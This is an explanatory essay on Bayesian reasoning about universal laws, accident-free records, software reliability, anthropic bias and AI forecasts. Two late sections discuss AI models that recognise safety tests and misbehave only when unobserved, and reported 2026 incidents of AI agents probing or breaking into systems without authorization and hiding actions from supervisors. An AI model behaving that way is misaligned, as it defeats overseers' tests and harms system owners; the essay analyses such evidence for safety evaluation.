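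With this change, the prior can include some probability for worlds with only one colour, some for worlds with two, and so on. Suppose a biologist studies a species whose members might be black, white or brown. She gives a probability of 0.2 to the species having only one colour, 0.3 to it having exactly two and 0.5 to it having all three. She divides the 0.2 equally among the three colours and the 0.3 equally among the three pairs, then spreads the probability in each case evenly over the possible proportions.

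The probability of "all are black" starts at about 0.07 and rises to 0.72 after ten black birds. If the eleventh bird is white, it falls to zero. The probability of "all are black or white", counting only worlds that contain both colours, is then 0.57, up from 0.10 at the start. So her evidence can support a new law immediately after refuting the old one, which can't happen under Haldane's simpler prior.

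Hintikka's approach shows that we can give a law a positive probability without violating any principle of consistent prediction. But the assumptions don't determine the biologist's probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If she gave no probability to worlds with one or two colours, she would have a prior of Carnap's kind.

### Laws as short programs

Hutter tries to derive the starting value from a general principle. He argues that if we set aside some probability for a success rate of 1, we should do the same for other special rates, such as 0, 1/2 for a coin and 1/6 for a die. Continuing in this way leads to a prior that gives some probability to every rate a computer could calculate. Solomonoff's method of prediction applies the same idea to whole series of observations. Hutter's *universal prior* gives a hypothesis a weight of

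2^(−K),

where K is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that prints "success" forever is short, so the law that every trial succeeds starts above zero. If the program took 20 bits, the weight would be about one in a million.

Even such a small weight limits the total doubt a person can have over an unbroken run of successes. Suppose she records her probability of failure just before each trial. Under Laplace's rule, these probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. With half the prior on the law, they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 0.645. Hutter proves that if a law has prior weight w, the sum can't exceed the natural logarithm of 1/w. For the 20-bit law, that limit is about 13.9.

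The proof uses the fact that a run of successes, however long, must be at least as probable as the law that predicts it. Each doubt reduces the probability of the run. If the doubts added up to infinity, that probability would fall toward zero as the run grew longer, so the law's probability would have to be zero, as it is under Laplace's rule.

With the universal prior, Solomonoff's method gives a higher chance of failure just after 2^20 unbroken successes than after a typical number of about the same size. This is because 2^20 is easy to describe, so a program that prints "success" 2^20 times and then "failure" is also fairly short. Grue-type rivals also keep some probability, and they keep more if the date of the change is simple. Hutter admits that this looks strange but doesn't think it is absurd, since programmers did expect trouble on 1 January 2000. Because total doubt is limited,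 the method can't give failure a high chance too often.

A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Changing languages alters program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of ten bits changes a law's weight by a factor of 1,024. Hutter acknowledges that predictions from short records can be arbitrary for this reason, and that no computer can calculate the prior exactly. So his approach replaces the choice of p with the choice of a language. However, the choice of language applies to all hypotheses at once, which makes it harder to adjust in favour of one law.

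### Is the starting value arbitrary?

Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, objects that the prior probability p that Jeffreys gives the law is arbitrary and that data can't supply it. He thinks the repair fixes the arithmetic but only relocates the problem of induction. He is right that p must come from somewhere other than the run of successes, but this is true of every prior, including the uniform one. The uniform prior also gives the law a probability of zero, which breaks *Cromwell's rule*, a rule Costa himself endorses. It forbids giving any empirical hypothesis a prior of 0 or 1, because no evidence could then change that probability.

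A long record makes the choice of p less important. If two people start with p at 0.01 and 0.9, their odds will always differ by a factor of 891, but after a million successes both will give the law a probability of at least 0.9999. A much smaller p needs a much longer record. If p is one in a million, the law needs about a million successes to reach even odds.

Ten laws also can't each have a prior probability of one half if at most one of them can be true, and a scientist can usually think of many more than ten. Lee (2020), in *Resolving the induction problem*, doubts that Newton or Einstein gave their own laws a prior of one half. The value 0.5 is convenient for showing how the formula works, but a scientist needs a better reason to use it for a particular law.

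### Can induction give complete confidence?

Lee wants to avoid choosing a prior. He claims that scientists can become completely confident in a law after a finite number of observations. On his account, one sunrise is enough for a confidence of 1 that the sun will rise forever. The first day without a sunrise would reduce that confidence to 0.

His method starts from a P-value, the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one. He calculates it for every possible rate and uses these P-values to distribute confidence over the rates. His supplementary material shows that the confidence in the law depends on whether he counts days with a sunrise or days without one. If he counts days with a sunrise, the method spreads confidence over rates below 1 and gives the law 0. If he counts days without one, the observed count is zero. The probability of at least zero such days is 1 whatever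 the rate, so the method puts all the confidence on a failure rate of exactly zero and gives the law 1.

These are two descriptions of the same data, and a good measure of support shouldn't change from 0 to 1 between them. Lee calls this dependence on the description "a little disturbing" but defends the second version because it is right in the long run. It accepts a true law from the start and rejects a false one after a failure, which will eventually occur.

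But being right eventually doesn't justify complete confidence now. If a fair coin lands heads on its first toss, the method gives complete confidence that it will always land heads. A machine that works 99% of the time will succeed 99 times, on average, before its first failure, and throughout that run the method gives complete confidence in a false law. Lee also hasn't avoided a prior, because his second version is equivalent to a beta prior with a = 1 and b = 0, which is improper and puts infinite weight on rates close to 1.

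Lee and Pawitan say that confidence is not a probability, which would explain why it can fall from 1 to 0 although a probability of 1 can't. Yet they also describe complete confidence as a 100% degree of belief. Their raven example suggests more caution, since their 95% confidence interval for the proportion of black ravens runs from 0.69 to 1 after ten black ravens and from 0.996 to 1 after 1,000. They call the second result very strong support, but not certainty.

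Costa's interpretation makes better sense of the method. He treats a confidence of 1 as a decision to act as if the law were true until something contradicts it. This can be sensible, for instance in quality control, but it doesn't tell the owner how much to bet that her machine will never fail. Lee's conclusion also assumes that his model of sunrises is true, yet he notes that the sun will eventually run out of energy. His method therefore gives complete confidence that the sun will always rise, which physicists know to be false.

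### Does science need exact laws?

The example of the sun raises a different doubt about the repair. Perhaps many universal laws are *idealizations*, useful claims that are nearly, but not exactly, true. The factory owner has good reason to think that "this machine always works" is an idealization, because machines wear out. If she is sure that it is false, she should give it a probability of zero, and the uniform prior no longer looks mistaken for doing the same.

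Even if an exact law might be true, a run of successes is poor evidence for it over a law with very rare exceptions. Suppose the owner gives a probability of 0.25 to the exact law, 0.25 to a success rate of 0.999999, and spreads the other 0.5 uniformly over all success rates from 0 to 1. After 1,000 successes, the exact law and its close rival each have a probability of about 0.50. If the rival's 0.25 had gone to the exact law instead, the law would have reached 0.999. Even five million successes would favour the exact law over the rival by a factor of only about 150.

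The meaning of an exact success rate of 1 isn't always clear, either. If the rate is a long-run frequency, a rate of 1 allows exceptions. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* gives several examples, including a series in which every prime-numbered trial is an exception. These exceptions never stop, but their share of all trials approaches zero. Hutter avoids this difficulty by also stating the law directly, as the claim that every observation is a success.

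One response is to replace exact laws with claims about what is nearly always true. *Solving the Problem of Induction* (2023) takes this approach and calculates that after seeing 30 swans, all white, someone can be 96.2% confident that more than 90% of swans are white. After 300, she can be 95.1% confident that more than 99% are. These figures agree with the earlier formula for a uniform prior, so they don't depend on giving the law any special probability. However, they assume a random sample of swans, which Europeans didn't have before they reached Australia, where there are black swans.

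Hutter considers this response reasonable but unattractive. Whether it is good enough depends on how many more cases matter. If the owner needs the machine to work ten more times, she already has a 99% chance under the uniform prior, and whether an exact law holds makes little practical difference. If she needs it to work a million more times, she has a 0.1% chance under the uniform prior and a 99.9% chance with half the prior on the law. She can't tell from her 1,000 successes which figure to trust, so she would do better to find out how the machine works and how its parts wear.

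The Goldbach conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is the sum of 5 and 3. Computers have checked every case up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* argues that so many successes would make the next unchecked number very likely to fit even if the conjecture were false. But even if the conjecture held for nearly every number, a single exception would refute it. The checked numbers are also the smallest ones, not a random sample, so Haldane's formula may overstate how strongly they support a claim about all the larger ones.

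## What does a long record without disaster show?

Even a dangerous activity usually goes well on any given day, so people who think the risk is high should also expect most days to pass without a disaster. When one failure would be a disaster, people often cite the past record as evidence of safety. They may point out, for example, that a chemical plant has run for years without an explosion, or that the people who warned about a new drug have been wrong every time.

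The *hazard* is the probability that an event happens in the next period or trial, given that it has not happened yet. How much a record without disaster should reassure us depends on whether the hazard stays the same or rises.

### A constant hazard

Suppose an engineer is 90% confident that a new process is safe, meaning that it will never explode. If she is wrong, she thinks it has a 2% chance of exploding each time it runs. A run without an explosion has a probability of 1 if the process is safe and 0.98 if it isn't, so its Bayes factor is only 1.02. After n clear runs, her confidence that the process is safe is

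0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.98ⁿ).

| Clear runs | Confidence that it is safe | Chance of this record if the hazard is 2% | Risk on the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 1 | 0.20% |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.82 | 0.17% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 0.36 | 0.08% |
| 150 | 0.995 | 0.05 | 0.01% |

Fifty clear runs raise her confidence only from 0.90 to 0.961, because a process with a 2% hazard per run has a 36% chance of producing the same record.

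Statisticians use the *rule of three* for such records. If n independent trials have produced no failures, the 95% upper bound on the hazard is about 3/n. This bound is the hazard h at which a clear record would have had only a 5% chance, so (1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so h is close to 3/n when n is large. Fifty clear runs give a bound of about 6%, and the engineer needs 150 to lower it to 2%. If none of the 1,500 patients in a drug trial has a serious reaction, the bound is 1 in 500, which would still allow 2,000 serious reactions among a million later patients.

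The probability that the hazard is below 3/n depends on the prior, which the rule doesn't take into account. It is about 95% under a uniform prior, but someone who started out 99% sure that the process had a 2% hazard, and 1% sure that it had none, would still be 83% sure of the 2% hazard after 150 clear runs.

### Why tests can't show that software is extremely reliable

Some industries require hazards to be far lower than any practical test could establish. A common requirement for passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this requirement isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. They ask how anyone could show that a program is this reliable.

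They assume that the program fails at a constant but unknown rate. For an observer with no prior opinion about that rate, their formula matches Sevilla and Erdil's later rule, which gives an unbroken run an even chance of doubling in length. A tester would therefore need a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of a billion more.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can do better, but nearly all her confidence must come from that prior trust. Suppose her prior is equivalent to having watched the program run for b hours without failing. After T hours of testing without a failure, the median time to the next failure is b + T hours. If she needs a median of a million hours and can test for only 1,000, b must already be 999,000.

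Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive over time. In one set of test data, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the remaining ones cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which makes the earlier record a less reliable guide.

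Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence could fill the gap. If a company used the same development method for five earlier products that all met the requirement, Laplace's rule gives the next product only a 6/7 chance of meeting it. Several teams can write separate versions of a program so that one version catches another's errors. But the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so this helps less than it would if they failed independently.

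They concluded that engineers might build a program this reliable, but nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time. One solution is to design systems that don't need such reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear power assumed that safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so a plant also needed separate safety mechanisms.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers thought that their message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry more about whether they could trust the simulation. The requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for a reactor 20 years earlier.

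### Starting with a chance of perfection

Littlewood and Strigini also argued that good engineering practice is evidence that a program has no faults, more than evidence that it fails at some particular low rate. This suggests giving some prior probability to perfection, as Jeffreys did for universal laws. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) defines perfect software as software that will never fail in a specific operating environment. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) describes a theory of certification in which following standards gives an assessor confidence that a program has no faults, and this confidence supports a cautious prediction that it won't fail. Rushby proposed testing the theory by experiment.

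An assessor might be able to defend 90% confidence that a program is perfect but have no idea how often it would fail if it weren't. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, she considers every prior that agrees with her stated beliefs and uses the one that gives the worst result (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022). *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives exact solutions for such problems.

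Suppose the program has handled 1,000 demands without failing, and the assessor wants to know whether it will handle 1,000 more. The worst prior puts the remaining 10% on a single failure rate. At a high rate, the program would probably have failed already, and at a very low one, it would probably survive the next 1,000 demands too. The worst rate is in between, at about one failure in 1,400 demands. With that prior, the program has a 0.974 chance of handling the next 1,000 demands, compared with a worst case of 0.90 before the test. After 10,000 demands without failure, the worst-case chance of handling the next 1,000 is 0.996.

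However, her worst-case confidence that the program is perfect stays at 0.90 after the test, unless she can also say something about how often an imperfect program would fail. The 10% probability she gives to the program being imperfect could all be on a failure rate so low that the program would almost certainly have passed anyway.

Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst prior needn't match the assessor's actual opinion, and that it changes with the claim she wants to make. Their calculation assumes that demands are independent, and they report that small departures from independence can matter a lot. For example, if 1,000 tests consist of 100 groups of ten nearly identical ones, a program that passes one test in a group will probably pass the other nine. The rule of three then gives a bound of about 3% instead of 0.3%.

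### When the hazard rises

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024), the American blogger Scott Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, but he takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. He then decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

Every drug is toxic at some dose, so the safe doses showed only that the limit was higher. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless up to 1,000 mg. If it isn't, she thinks the lethal dose is equally likely to lie in any of the ten 100 mg steps up to that dose. The patient raises his dose one step at a time.

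| Safe steps so far | Probability that the drug is harmless up to 1,000 mg | Probability that the next step is lethal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.091 |

Each safe step rules out one possible lethal dose, which makes every remaining possibility more probable, including that the next step is lethal. The patient is right that his record makes the drug more likely to be harmless up to 1,000 mg, but he is wrong to infer that the next increase is safer than the last. In the engineer's case, each clear run did lower the risk of the next one.

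Alexander applies the same reasoning to the war in Ukraine. Some commentators argued that people who feared escalation had been proved wrong, since the United States had supplied several new kinds of weapon and Russia hadn't used nuclear weapons. He compares a theory that each new kind of weapon carries a 2% risk of a nuclear attack with a theory that it carries none. If the two start at even odds, three new weapons without an attack lower the probability of the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%, and the estimated risk from the next weapon from 1% to 0.97%.

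This calculation uses a constant risk, although Alexander thinks the risk grows as the provocations become more serious. If the risks under the first theory had instead been 1%, 2% and 3% for the three weapons, the theory's probability would still have fallen to about 48.5%. But if the risk under that theory were 4% for the fourth weapon, the overall estimate for that weapon would be 1.9%, nearly four times the 0.5% estimate for the first.

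### Repeated false alarms

A long record without disaster still counts against a forecaster who said that disaster was likely each time. The figures below compare forecasters who gave different probabilities of disaster with a rival who said there was no risk. Each pair starts at even odds.

| Probability of disaster given each time | Chance of three clear trials if the forecaster is right | Probability that the forecaster is right after three clear trials |
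|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.941 | 0.485 |
| 20% | 0.512 | 0.339 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Three trials without disaster almost completely discredit the forecaster who said 90%, but hardly affect the one who said 2%. The doctor in the drug example never put the chance that the next step would be lethal above 9.1%, so at each step she expected the patient to be fine.

An observer who stops believing an alarmist should return to the estimate of the risk he held before the alarm, which may not be zero. Alexander gives the example of a pundit who wrongly predicts that Fidel Castro is about to die. Someone who stops believing the pundit should go back to the usual death rate for a man of Castro's age. Alexander says he once forgot this and dismissed concerns that an elderly politician had dementia because earlier alarms had seemed false. He later estimated the risk of developing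 dementia at that age as 4% a year, which meant about an 8% chance that the answer had changed in the two years since he had last checked.

The reply that something will happen eventually also needs support. We know that people die and that any drug is toxic at some dose. But if the dispute is over whether a disaster will ever happen, a forecaster can't assume that it will and treat every clear year as a delay. In the drug example, the doctor's confidence that the drug was harmless up to 1,000 mg rose with each safe step, and a tenth safe step would have made her certain.

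### Dramatic events that people already expected

A rare disaster may be expected over a long enough period, so its occurrence may call for only a small update. Alexander's example is pandemics caused by laboratory accidents. Suppose that before COVID-19, someone thought the chance of such a pandemic was equally likely to be 33% or 10% per decade, which gave her an overall estimate of 21.5%. If she learned that a laboratory accident had caused COVID-19, her estimate for the next decade should rise to 27.7%. If she learned that no such accident had caused it, her estimate should fall to 19.8%. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous research at 27.7% should probably also ban it at 19.8%.

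This argument works for someone who already took the risk seriously. Suppose she had instead been 90% confident that the chance was 0.1% per decade and 10% confident that it was 10%. Her estimate would have been 1.1%, and one such pandemic should raise it to 9.2%. Alexander accepts that people should update a lot on an event they had thought extremely unlikely, or one that reveals a change in how the world works.

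### Good behaviour in AI tests

Alexander also applies his drug argument to artificial intelligence. In 2024, California considered a law requiring safety tests for AI models slightly larger than the biggest at the time. According to *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, some people objected that safety advocates had also worried about earlier, smaller models, which had turned out to be safe. Alexander thinks they made the patient's mistake, because AI will become more powerful and more dangerous. He would be surprised if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists by 2500.

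Someone can accept this and still doubt that such abilities will lead to disaster, since defences may improve too. But the good record of weak models is poor evidence about strong ones, because a model that can't break into a bank's computers will have a clean record whether or not it would break in if it were able to.

Tests of more capable models face another difficulty. If a model always recognises a test and behaves badly only when it isn't being tested, it will pass every test, as the machine with a cracked bearing did. More passes won't rule out such behaviour.

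A model that sometimes fails to recognise tests is easier to catch than one that always recognises them. Suppose a model behaves badly whenever it doesn't recognise a test, and this happens in 1% of tests. It would then have about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests. If it failed to recognise only one test in 10,000, that chance would be 97%. But if more realistic tests raised the share it fails to recognise to 20%, its chance of passing 14 of them would be below 5%. Making tests more realistic may therefore provide more evidence than running the same ones many more times.

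### The AI incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into or probed outside computer systems without authorization. Several of these incidents happened while the companies were testing the agents. How much the incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how likely people on each side should have considered them beforehand.

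Suppose the worried hypothesis is that capable agents will often exceed their permissions and developers don't yet know how to stop them. The unworried hypothesis is that such behaviour is rare and easy to fix. Suppose also that, if the worried hypothesis were true, there was an 80% chance of disclosures like these during those three months. If the unworried hypothesis were true, the chance might have been 40%, because companies run so many agents that a few will go wrong, or only 5%.

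| Prior for the worried hypothesis | Chance of disclosures under the unworried hypothesis | Posterior after disclosures | Posterior if there had been none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40% | 0.947 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 5% | 0.993 | 0.655 |
| 0.20 | 40% | 0.333 | 0.077 |
| 0.20 | 5% | 0.800 | 0.050 |

The incidents should make an observer who was already worried only slightly more worried, because she expected something like them. If there had been none, she should have become much less worried. An unworried observer's worry should increase more, especially if she had thought that such incidents would hardly ever happen.

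These likelihoods are invented, and fair ones are hard to choose in hindsight. A worried observer may now feel that the incidents were inevitable, and an unworried one may feel that she always expected a few.

The number of incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how many agents were running. If one run in a million goes wrong, three million runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one incident. Outsiders may also hear about only some incidents. The details of a case may therefore be better evidence than the count. An agent that misunderstands the limits of its task and one that hides its actions from its supervisors each add one to the total, but hiding is much harder to explain as a simple mistake.

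Someone can become much more confident that agents exceed their permissions without becoming much more confident that a catastrophe will happen. The posterior probability of a hypothesis can't exceed its prior probability divided by the probability of the observation. If someone gave a catastrophe a 20% chance and the incidents an 80% chance, learning of the incidents can raise their probability of a catastrophe to at most 25%. If they gave a catastrophe 1% and the incidents 10%, it could rise to 10%, but only if a catastrophe could never happen without such incidents first.

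### Disasters that leave no observers

Some disasters would kill everyone who could have recorded them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes the historical record misleadingly reassuring. In a version of their main example, 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption over a million years, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving one. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, and intelligent life survives on 50 of the other 500. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still have intelligent life, or one in 11, therefore have an eruption in their past. The actual chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high.

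The difference grows as the eruptions become deadlier. If nobody could survive one, every observer would find a clear record, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that, for events that would certainly wipe out humanity, we should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record. Other evidence can help. For example, we can use what we know about the stars near the Sun to judge the risk that one will pass close enough to disturb Earth's orbit.

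In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) replies that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that we couldn't have had different evidence. Our survival is part of that evidence, and it suggests that deadly events are rare.

Suppose life has survived 11 periods of a million years each, and geologists find signs of exactly one eruption. As before, life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. We can compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 with the hypothesis that it is 1/11, the frequency in the record.

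| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Which hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.0014 | 0.391 | 1/11, by a factor of 281 |
| One eruption, given that life survived | 0.386 | 0.099 | 1/2, by a factor of 3.9 |
| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 1/11, by a factor of 72 |

Thomas agrees that, given our survival, finding one eruption is evidence for a rate higher than one in 11. But he argues that Ćirković and colleagues overlook how strongly survival favours a low rate. The two effects together give the same factor of 72 as treating the eruptions as heads in 11 tosses of a coin of unknown bias. Once we know how many eruptions there were, the chance of surviving them all doesn't depend on the eruption rate, so survival is no further evidence about that rate.

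Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. She could have found that an eruption had ended life on Earth, so she has no reason to think her own existence biases the record. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything she knows about its history. The main difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas doesn't see how either could learn anything about volcanoes from that. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) makes a similar point about observers on a planet where the colour of the sky is linked to past catastrophes. They can't learn anything about the risk from the colour that they couldn't already learn from the historical record.

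Thomas thinks people find the anthropic shadow convincing because they compare it with cases that differ in an important way. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are weak evidence for the diet, because she would probably have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If she had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and they had all lived to 100, this would be good evidence for it.

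His argument depends partly on a disputed question about people who don't know who they are. Such a person should think she is more likely to be Jill if few people exist than if many do. Learning that she is Jill would therefore favour worlds with fewer people, including worlds where an eruption ended life on Earth early. Whether this should change her estimate of the eruption rate depends on what probabilities she should have assigned before she knew who she was. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chance shouldn't depend on such an unusual situation, but he expects others to disagree.

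If Thomas is right, we can use humanity's survival to estimate the natural risk of extinction. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.0015% a year, or 0.15% a century. But this bound covers only hazards that have been present at a roughly constant level throughout that time. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, so the same rule gives an upper bound of nearly 4% a year on the risk that they will cause human extinction.

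## How should AI progress that goes as expected change forecasts?

Forecasters consider how quickly new AI models improve, as well as how long AI has gone without causing a disaster. Many expect the recent rate of improvement to roughly continue. If the next model improves about as much as they predicted, they have to decide how much to change their forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.85 to the trend continuing for several more years and 0.15 to a slowdown. She predicts that the next model's gain on a certain test will fall within a stated range, with a probability of 0.8 if the trend continues and 0.3 if progress is slowing. The overall probability that the gain falls within the range is therefore 0.68 + 0.045 = 0.725. If it does, her confidence in the trend rises from 0.85 to 0.68/0.725, or about 0.94. If it doesn't, her confidence falls to 0.17/0.275, or about 0.62.

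The figure for a miss averages two very different cases, a gain below the range and a gain above it. Suppose that if the trend continues, the gain has a 0.1 chance of falling below the range and a 0.1 chance of exceeding it, while in a slowdown the chances are 0.68 and 0.02. Her confidence in the trend then falls to 0.45 if the gain is below the range and rises to 0.97 if it is above. If it is above, she should also consider whether progress is speeding up, a possibility she left out.

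The width of the range matters too. If she had predicted only that the new model would beat the old one, she might have given this a probability of 0.99 if the trend continues and 0.95 if it slows. If that prediction came true, her confidence would rise only from 0.85 to 0.855.

### From the trend to a catastrophe

A test result gives different amounts of support to the claims that AI is improving steadily, that it will soon transform the world, and that it will end in disaster, though people often treat it as evidence for all three. Suppose the forecaster thinks transformative AI, which would change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, has a 40% chance of arriving within ten years if the trend continues and a 10% chance if it doesn't. She also thinks AI has a 20% chance of eventually causing a catastrophe if transformative AI arrives within that time, and a 2% chance otherwise.

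| Hypothesis | Before | After a hit | After a miss | Bayes factor of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 0.850 | 0.938 | 0.618 | 2.67 |
| Transformative AI arrives within ten years | 0.355 | 0.381 | 0.285 | 1.12 |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 0.084 | 0.089 | 0.071 | 1.06 |

In this example, the hit makes a catastrophe more probable only by supporting the trend and so making transformative AI more probable. The effect weakens at each step because the trend could continue without producing transformative AI within ten years, and transformative AI could arrive without a catastrophe. Even if she became certain that the trend would continue, her probability of a catastrophe would rise only to 9.2%. To raise it further, she would need other evidence, for example about whether developers can control the systems they build.

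### Measuring the trend

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. By its figures, the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. This was close to what someone would have forecast if they expected the recent trend to continue, and clearly above the score of about 159 that a return to the older rate of about eight points a year would have produced.

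Another research organisation, METR, measures an AI system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, METR's figures were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, 214 minutes for GPT-5, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure longer time horizons.

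This limit makes later results much less useful. Suppose the next model's true time horizon would be 20 hours if progress is slowing and 60 hours if the trend continues. METR's tasks might show only "at least 16 hours" in both cases, which would give a Bayes factor of 1.

Tests scored out of 100% have a similar problem when they are *saturated*, meaning that the best models already answer nearly everything correctly. Suppose a new model doubles the odds of answering each question correctly. A score of 50% would rise to 67%, but a score of 98% would rise only to 99%. On a 100-question test, that second gain is one question, which could easily be luck. A saturated test can still reveal a large setback, but another high score is weak evidence of whether progress is fast or slow. To keep learning about the trend, forecasters need harder tests.

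### Turning a trend into a date

Even a reliable trend doesn't show when AI will reach a particular milestone. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) revised their forecasts for the "automated coder" milestone, which they define as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Over three months, Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

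METR's time horizons had kept growing, but faster than the forecasters had estimated. They had put the doubling time at 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now put it at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Small changes in a growth rate can shift a forecast a lot. If an automated coder required ten more doublings, for example, shortening each from 5.5 to 4 months would bring the date forward by 15 months.

Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need at an 80% success rate from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this alone would bring the date forward by about six months. So part of his revision came from a new judgement about what the milestone requires, which he couldn't have got from the trend.

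By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's dates had become only slightly earlier, but they said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they felt somewhat more confident because their model and evidence had improved. New evidence can make very early and very late dates less probable while leaving the median almost unchanged, so the median alone doesn't show everything a forecaster has learned.

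Lifland and colleagues also described "huge weaknesses" in using time horizons to predict when an automated coder will arrive. Nobody knows how long a time horizon such a coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. People also disagree about whether growth in time horizons will accelerate. They therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their software engineers, and preferred the second.

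### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity and related technologies. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting events. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to resolve. AI improved faster than either group had expected.

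| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on the MATH test | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| AI's score on the MMLU test | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| AI's score on the QuALITY test | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results are not independent, because faster progress in AI generally would raise performance on all four tests. If we treat each group's forecasts as a hypothesis and multiply the ratios as though the results were independent, we get a factor of about 65 in favour of the experts. If all four results reflected faster general progress, the factor might be closer to three. An observer who counted them as four separate surprises would put far too much trust in the experts.

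The experts also expected more progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. Over all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. This is some reason to start with a high probability that a trend will continue, although the simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events.

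More recent comparisons also suggest that most people expected too little from AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and that AI experts had done somewhat better. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd said he had been too cautious himself, because his figures for what a "continuation of trend" would bring by the end of 2026 were too low.

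Forecasts for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a very wide range of mental work, have remained much more cautious than some of these results might suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Its definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

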